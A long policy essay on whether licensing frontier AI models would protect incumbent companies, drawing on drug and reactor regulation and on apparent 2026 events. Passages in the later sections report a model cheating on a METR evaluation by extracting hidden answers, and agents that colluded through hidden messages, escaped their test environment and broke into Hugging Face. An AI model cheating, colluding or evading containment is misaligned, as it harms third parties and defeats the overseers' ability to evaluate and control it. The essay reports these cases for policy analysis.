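The exemption helps the smallest companies but burdens those just above the threshold. A company whose budget grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on a $50 million bill, which leaves it with $460 million. It would need a budget of $540 million to have as much left as before. It therefore has a reason to stay small, or to sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department. Companies just above the threshold are also more likely to challenge the leaders than the exempt companies are.

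Congress could phase in the charge, but someone would still have to pay for the tests. Lower government fees alone wouldn't help much if AI reviews turned out like NuScale's, where most of the cost came from producing the evidence.

Exempting small companies can also leave a dangerous model unlicensed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licences only from companies with many users and large sales. The paper points out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also proposes covering large developers rather than particular models. A rule based on company size spares newcomers, but it would not cover a dangerous model built by one of them.

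Free public testing would cut the cost of licensing without exempting anybody, but the government would need people who can do the tests. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says that senior officials fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, within days. Its staff were also reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a period of alarm about AI in 2026. If the government can't test a model, the developer has to, and a small company's costs rise again.

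### Waiting while rivals sell

Delay can hurt even a company that could easily afford the review. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on a capabilities index, and the median top-ranked model has held first place for about 49 days. If one company had to wait 45 days while its rivals released models on their usual schedule, it could lose nearly all of its time in the lead. A 45-day delay is less than 1% of the 20-year term of a drug patent.

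A licence would make every frontier developer wait, though. If each review took 45 days, every model would come out 45 days later and still spend about seven weeks in first place. The public would wait longer for each improvement, but an equal delay wouldn't by itself change which company was ahead.

Established companies would have an advantage during the wait for approval because they could keep selling models that were already approved. Suppose an established company earns $1 billion a month from an approved model, while a newcomer spends $40 million a month and has nothing to sell yet. Over a 45-day wait, the newcomer spends about $60 million and the established company earns $1.5 billion, some of it from customers who would have switched to the newcomer's model. If Congress let existing models stay on the market, as it did with old drugs in 1962, the advantage would be greatest when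 the law took effect.

Reviews might also take longer for some companies than for others. Large drug companies with a record at the FDA have tended to get faster approvals. If an AI authority needed 30 days for a company it had reviewed before and 60 for a new applicant, two companies that finished equally good models on the same day would release them 30 days apart, which is more than half of the typical stay in first place.

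A model can sell well without ranking first on an index, because many customers prefer a cheaper model to the best one. A company that competes on price would therefore lose less than the seven-week figure suggests.

Frequent updates would make the problem worse. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote that developers update AI systems every week or even every day. They argued that if audits and assessments needed formal sign-off, many would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Guha and colleagues add that regulators would have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new licence.

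The FDA has begun to let companies that make medical devices using AI submit a plan for future changes. The first approval then covers limited updates, though not a change in the kind of patient the device is for. A similar rule for frontier models would save all developers time, but it would save the most for companies that already had a licence, because they could improve their approved models immediately while a newcomer was still waiting for its first approval.

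The FDA's record with AI medical devices is mildly reassuring. Guha and colleagues report that it approved 221 of them in 2023, up from 64 in 2018, so its reviews have not prevented rapid growth. But the totals don't show how many approvals went to new companies, and a program that reads X-rays is much easier to review than a general-purpose model.

### Whose methods become the standard

A licensing regulator would have to decide what counts as a good safety test, and the leading experts on testing frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Thierer and Chilson argue that a single-industry regulator is especially prone to capture, partly because the agency and the industry both dislike disruption. Established companies that helped design the rules could raise their rivals' costs. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this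 can happen even when lawmakers mean well, because they lack expertise and turn to the firms they want to regulate.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law gives some support to this worry. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are no agreed methods for evaluating several of the main risks, including loss of control. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop these methods later, with the companies it would be evaluating.

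A standard could then exclude a safe model just because it works differently. OpenAI says it monitors everything its Astra model does, including its chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while it works through a problem. If the law required every developer to do the same, a model that produced no readable chain of thought would fail, even if its developer had a better way to catch misbehaviour. Similarly, TerraPower needed exemptions from reactor rules written for water-cooled designs. OpenAI hasn't asked for such a narrow rule. It wants developers to monitor their models and show that their safeguards work, which leaves more room for other methods.

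Secret standards are harder on newcomers, who can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) says that the rules for reviewing frontier models are already secret and that only established companies have read them. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons might help an attacker. The government could still reduce the established companies' advantage by giving newcomers the same access under the same security rules.

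Guha and colleagues suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes" before licensing begins. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, so both can learn what to measure. This would help with the standards problem only if small companies took part, because otherwise the regulator would learn the large companies' methods sooner.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download a model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that rules meant to make models safe would end this practice for the most capable ones. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to stop people from using it directly. That would leave a restricted service such as ChatGPT, run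 by a company that keeps the full model for itself.

Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, worried more about power than prices. He wrote that if AI became extremely powerful, people with the full model would have an enormous advantage over those with only the restricted service, including governments trying to regulate AI. He also thought a licensing board would be a prime target for regulatory capture, because new companies would need its permission to build anything as good as the best existing model.

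His argument succeeds against a law that requires a guarantee of no harm, but neither drug approval nor reactor licensing requires one. An authority could test a model with its safeguards removed and license it for download if it added little to what criminals can already do. Many open-weight models could pass such a test.

The difficulty comes when open-weight models become more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects them to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The developer of an equally capable closed model could point out that it watches its users, can block anyone who misuses the model and can withdraw it. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

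No subsidy or faster review would get such a model a licence, so Congress would have to choose between the competition and the protection.

The loss of competition could be considerable, because a start-up that adapts an open-weight model doesn't have to pay to train one from scratch. Truth on the Market's *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025) says that having commercial, open and hybrid routes into the industry lowers the capital that new companies need. Safety could suffer too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when thousands of apps rely on the same model, one security flaw can affect all of them. And if many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person.

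If an open-weight model did get a licence, start-ups could benefit from a rule like the one for generic drugs, whose makers rely on the original company's trials. A start-up that adapted a licensed model would only need to show that its changes had not made the model more dangerous. The rule would be little help to a company that trained a model from scratch, because two models trained separately can behave very differently.

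### Costs that keep companies out already

Defenders of licensing can answer that the price of computing power already keeps most newcomers out. If training a model costs $1 billion, a $50 million review adds 5%, which would probably not deter investors willing to provide the first billion. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that restricted access to data could also protect established companies.

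This is a good answer for today's largest models, but it weakens as training gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open models in mid-2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. If the cost of training a model that reaches the licensing threshold fell from $1 billion to $100 million while the review still cost $50 million, the review would add 50% to the training cost instead of 5%. A licensing requirement that hardly affected competition when Congress passed it could later become a large barrier, unless Congress raised the threshold or the tests got cheaper.

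Kapoor and Narayanan instead conclude from falling costs that a licence would be impossible to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore it, and governments would need ever more surveillance of data centres to catch them. They think licensing would bring a few years' delay at most.

Licensing could increase concentration, as Kapoor and Narayanan claim, even if some developers evade it, because it wouldn't affect everyone in the same way. A start-up that wants to sell to banks and hospitals has to obey the law, but a criminal group or a developer in an uncooperative country can ignore it. The licence could exclude honest competitors and still miss some of the most dangerous developers. How much this matters depends on the licensing threshold. If only a few companies can reach it, evasion is hard to hide, but the law covers few of the cheaper models that Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

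### What the companies asked for

Andreessen's charge is also about motives. It implies that a company seeking protection from competitors would ask for licensing, for duties that are hard on small rivals, and for limits on open-weight models. He said in 2023 that companies were lobbying to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source competitors.

The 2023 requests for licensing partly fit these predictions. Altman asked for a licence, but only above a certain level of capability. Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft proposed licences for both large models and the data centres that host them. Microsoft owns many of these data centres, so it could have expected the data-centre licence to burden smaller cloud companies more.

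By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary on OpenAI's June proposal, quotes the company as wanting CAISI to test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI was therefore asking for a rule giving CAISI access to models, rather than a licensing requirement. It also wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In August 2025, it had warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). A single set of rules would save OpenAI money, but would also help smaller companies with fewer lawyers.

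OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and not to entrench incumbents or restrict open-weight models.

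OpenAI had also signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred others. Anthropic did not sign. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which is compatible with strict limits later. So Andreessen's third prediction looks wrong about OpenAI, at least judging by its public position, and uncertain about Anthropic.

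The Next Web was still suspicious, arguing that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane's exemption addresses this for most small companies, but not for one that reaches the frontier, which is the newcomer OpenAI has most reason to fear. The Next Web also lists a mandatory evaluation of a model's alignment before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but Lehane describes this as a step OpenAI adopted for its own Astra model and doesn't ask Congress to require it.

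NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House made the same accusation as Andreessen, that the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance. OpenAI had other reasons to change its mind. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* says OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want rules that reassure investors, even if the rules didn't keep out newcomers.

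Political spending doesn't always put large companies and start-ups on opposite sides either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supports Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI laws. So do the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, including the investor who accused large companies of wanting regulation. The Next Web notes that Brockman's money is his own, not OpenAI's.

Another of Lehane's proposals may deserve more suspicion than the call for a law. He wants frontier companies to start writing industry standards together, with or without the government, and says the world needs shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. That could be a sensible response to a dangerous race, but if the leading companies set those limits themselves, competitors would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Such an agreement would be closer to a cartel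 than a licence from a public authority would be.

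## 2023 to 2026: what an AI developer could be asked to prove

A regulator can run a licensing system only if it can define the product, measure the danger and find out when somebody breaks the rules. Carpenter and Ezell compared frontier AI with drugs on all three points. They concluded that the conditions for FDA-style approval may not exist yet, but that it was too early to call the obstacles permanent.

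### Whether a model is like a drug

Every dose of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can use results from thousands of patients to help predict how the drug will affect the next one. An AI model's behavior, by contrast, can change with further training or with the software around it, which might let it search the web or run programs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a changed model counts as a new one, or how much we can learn about one version from an accident with another.

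The dangers of AI are also less familiar than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, because many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have long measured how often it happens and what follows. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe. AI testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the people who stress-tested American finance before 2008 but didn't imagine a bad enough fall in house prices.

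It is also hard to sell an unapproved drug through ordinary medical channels, because insurers and doctors would notice. A company can train a model in private, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that data-centre owners could report them. American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. But enforcement is imperfect for drugs too. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

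The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices in *Safe before sale* (2023). The report, which draws on interviews with 20 experts, found the models at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. The institute recommended advance notice of large training runs, approval before release with the burden of proof on developers, and a second approval for some high-risk uses. It acknowledged that the FDA mostly judges a device in one narrow setting, so a similar review could miss the unexpected abilities of a general-purpose model.

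The AI Now Institute (2024) thought the FDA's approach would work best for specific applications of AI, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective. It warned of "potentially intractable" problems in approving the underlying models. Its report, *Lessons from the FDA Model*, added that AI policy had focused on risk and neglected whether the systems work.

The comparison with drugs falls short when a regulator has to weigh benefits against dangers. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows what patients gain from it, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single benefit to weigh.

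Requiring approval for each use of an AI model would not stop a criminal from using the model to break into computers, because the criminal would never seek approval. A regulator could reasonably review a hospital chatbot as it reviews a medical device, but a licence meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover the model itself. Such a licence would be more like a reactor licence, which requires adequate protection no matter how useful the electricity would be.

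### Safety cases

Reactor builders could not run controlled trials, so they relied on calculations and partial experiments. A safety case organises that kind of evidence into "a structured argument" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. They have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers could use safety cases for their own decisions or to satisfy a regulator, but that safety cases need more work before they can substantially inform decisions.

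Suppose a developer wants to offer a model online and claims that it will not help a novice make a dangerous virus. The safety case might divide that claim into four smaller ones:

- The model refuses dangerous requests.
- A separate filter catches most of the requests that get past the refusals.
- The company notices users who keep trying, and blocks them.
- Thieves cannot copy the model and run it without these safeguards.

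The developer then has to support each claim with evidence, such as results from experts hired to attack the filter. The reviewer also has to check how the claims combine. If the model fails to refuse 5% of dangerous requests and the filter misses 5% of those, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% get through. But if the tricks that get past the model always get past the filter too, 5% get through, twenty times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would not show which case applies.

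A safety case alone does not put the burden of proof on anyone, because a company could write one and release the model even if nobody else found it convincing. If the model needed a licence, the authority would have to accept the argument before release, so any gap in it would count against the developer.

A safety case lets the developer choose what kind of evidence to present, whereas the substantial-evidence test for drugs requires one kind. This flexibility is useful while researchers are still learning how to test AI, but it also makes the standard of proof depend heavily on the reviewer, as it does with reactors.

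### Deciding in advance what counts

Before a drug trial begins, researchers choose the outcome they will use to judge the drug, such as the number of patients alive after a year. This is called the endpoint, and they cannot switch to a more flattering one later without others noticing. AI testers, by contrast, often have to decide how to score a result after seeing what the model did.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

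| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures robust. The right method depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, while a regulator worried about hacking might count finding a hidden answer as a skill.

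METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI. This may well be sound expert judgment, but it resembles the AEC's judgments about reactors more than the result of a drug trial.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A licensing authority would need its own legal right to test the model and publish its findings.

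Controlled trials of AI are possible, however. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the main endpoint in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

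Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This does not prove that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without it, and because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

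A computer-based test produced more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Solving such problems is a surrogate endpoint for success at laboratory work, much as tumour shrinkage is for survival. A regulator would have to decide before testing whether to accept scores on these problems or require results from a laboratory.

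The burden of proof could decide the outcome in cases like these. A law might, for example, restrict models with a time horizon above 24 hours. When METR counted cheating as failure, its best estimate was well below that limit, but the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. Neither a developer required to prove that its model was under the limit nor an authority required to prove that it was over could do so.

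If a rule barred models that more than double a novice's chance of success, the laboratory trial would leave the same doubt. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong's team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. It ended in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared the following February, the AI companies had newer models. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than the roughly 49 days that a leading model typically stays in first place. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. A regulator could still use such trials to learn which quicker tests predict success in a laboratory, and then run those tests on each new model.

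Models may also behave differently when somebody is testing them, as Carpenter and Ezell note, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a good result in a drug trial.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing itself can also be dangerous. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both in many of its training runs.

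One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later responded to a related security problem did not understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

In July, OpenAI tested its models on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI for six days (METR, 2026). Their report also describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

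A licence required only for release would not have covered the break-in, because it happened during testing and the main model was never meant for the public. An authority might even have approved that model for release. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it was given the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not applied those protections in the July tests. The figure comes from the company's own experiments, but it suggests that a review of the finished product can miss a danger inside the company.

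OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do after the most serious alarms. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous, whereas the new procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

### Before training, internal use or release

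Congress could require approval at any of three stages, or at more than one.

| Approval required before | What the authority could examine | Would it have covered the July break-in? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security, monitoring and the planned computing power | Yes | There is no finished model to test |
| Internal use | The trained model and the plan for containing it | Only if testing counts as use | The authority needs tests that may themselves be dangerous |
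| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | No | Accidents and theft can happen earlier |

Approval before training would resemble a reactor's construction permit. The authority would judge a plan before the developer had spent most of its money, which would reduce the pressure to approve that Justice Douglas feared in the Fermi 1 case. But the authority would have to predict what the model could do, and the requirement would delay many harmless training runs.

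A training permit might not have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Requiring good monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

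A simple ban on internal use before approval would not work, because the authority could not judge a model that nobody was allowed to test. Drug law deals with the same problem by letting a company test an unapproved drug on people once it has notified the FDA. The AEC likewise had the Fermi 1 reactor raise its power in stages. A similar AI rule could let a developer test a model under agreed restrictions, then require approval before its staff used the model for ordinary work.

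This part of drug law is a better precedent for the July break-in than final approval is. Most of the known harm from thalidomide in the United States also happened during trials.

Approval before release would let the authority examine the most complete evidence, including how the safeguards work together. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan combines this approval with advance notice of large training runs. With notice alone, the authority would know about a dangerous run but could not stop it.

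METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' own policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its duties under Californian and EU law, mainly covers models available outside the company, and includes internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. An authority could therefore attach approvals to tests that companies already plan, but it would need wider access to models they use internally.

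### Updates and downloads

OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that changing the instructions and software around a model can make it much less dangerous, so a later update that undid those changes could make it much more dangerous. A licence for the trained model alone would not cover such an update, while a licence for the whole system might require a new review every time the developer rewrote an instruction.

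A safety case could help, because it shows which claims a change affects. Replacing a filter with a faster version might require only a new test of that filter. Letting the model send emails could affect several claims, so the developer would have to prove more of the case again. The authority would still need to check some supposedly minor changes itself, since developers would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

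The change may also come from another company, since many companies build products on somebody else's model and can add or remove safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might need to approve what these companies do too. But the companies often know too little about the original model to test it properly. The original developer could supply the missing evidence, or the licence could forbid customers from changing the safeguards that the safety case relies on.

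Nobody can enforce such a condition once people have downloaded a model's weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and hosting sites to restrict or withdraw models that prove harmful. This works for a model customers use through a company's own service, but not for downloaded copies.

A developer should therefore need stronger evidence to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model as a service. Accelerated approval, as used for drugs, would not work for a downloadable model, because the authority could not withdraw it if the later evidence was bad. The developer would also have to consider what people might do with the model after further training or with better software. As a compromise, the authority could license the model as a monitored service for several months before deciding whether to allow downloads, although months without incident would not show how criminals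 might modify it.

### When the threshold ages

A threshold based on training compute becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed halves each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer need a licence under a 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover it, along with many harmless models that use the same amount of compute less efficiently.

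Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses once it is running. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible for the July break-in used an extremely large amount of "reasoning effort", meaning they did far more computation while working on their tasks. The same trained model can therefore be more dangerous when its operator lets it work longer.

Lehane wants Congress to base national rules on capability instead. That would follow the danger more closely, but METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the evaluator scored cheating. A capability threshold would have to specify the tests and the scoring, and someone would have to keep both up to date.

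Congress could use both measures. A fairly low compute threshold would determine which developers had to notify the authority and provide their models for testing, and the test results would determine which models needed a licence. The authority would need the power to lower the threshold without a new act of Congress. More developers would have to submit to testing, but a harmless model would not need a full licence just because its training used a lot of computing power.

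## April to October 2026: the White House clears models without a licensing law

While licensing bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration began deciding who could use the most capable American models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to the blogger thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, officials soon kept the programme from expanding.

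In May some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", but the draft executive order was much weaker, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have let developers give the government up to 90 days with a new model, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when Trump called it off after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

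On 2 June the president signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers, based on the classified tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria won't go through the public comment process usual for federal standards.

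The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for a licence, but they can still impose one under another law, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

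On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, which it had just released to the public. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

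Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can block every such method, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

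Anthropic had also spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government. The testing gave the company no protection because it didn't end in an approval the company could rely on. A drug company in the same position would be entitled to a hearing, even if the health secretary had suspended its drug in an emergency.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios could not establish how Anthropic had satisfied him. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, more than a third of the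 time a leading model typically stays in first place.

### From GPT-5.6 to the accord

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, but with no published order requiring it to wait, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release quickly. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

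Around 1 August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that the executive order required, but kept it secret. Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

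On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and set up independent oversight committees, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments requires the government to approve a model, so the accord is little evidence that a licensing system exists.

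### Whether this amounts to a licence

That case comes mainly from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues similarly, from a libertarian position, that the order's disclaimer means nothing if the government can severely restrict any model released without clearance.

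The administration answers that the review is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a particular danger. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order includes no penalty for staying out, but they warn that companies outside the scheme could be at a disadvantage for government contracts. The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

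In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, undercut this answer with a warning that makes the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. He told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, but added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

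The table compares both forms of executive control with drug approval.

| | Drug approval since 1962 | June export controls | Review under the executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Safety and substantial evidence of effect | None specific to AI models | None, and the test for coverage is classified |
| Burden of proof | On the maker | On Anthropic in practice | Not stated |
| Deadline for a decision | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | None in the letter | None, but access lasts up to 30 days |
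| Reasons | The FDA tells the company what is missing | No specific details | Test results shared "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court | Very limited | None under the order |
| Without approval | Off the market | No access for foreigners | Free to release, but at risk of export controls |

The unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps in the last column. On the public evidence, the review works most like a notice rule, except that the government's power to object comes from the threat of export controls. "De facto licensing" describes the pressure on companies fairly well but is less accurate about the law, because a real licence would also limit what officials could ask for.

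The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that without those limits a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election. The government's testers are poorly placed to resist political pressure. Their centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

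The episode offers little support for the durability claim, because one official's letter imposed the burden Anthropic carried in June and another letter removed it. The evidence on the moat claim is mixed. Secret rules favour the companies that have seen them, but the only developer to lose its models was an established one.

### What export-control law allows

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the Commerce Department can privately inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

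Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for the ban because the ban also applied to Canadians.

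Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the authority was plausible but that its strength depended on what Commerce was controlling. A model's weights most clearly count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign employees rather than its customers. Some outputs, such as help with writing attack software, might also count as controlled information, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs.

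Ordinary use of a model is the hardest activity to call an export, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

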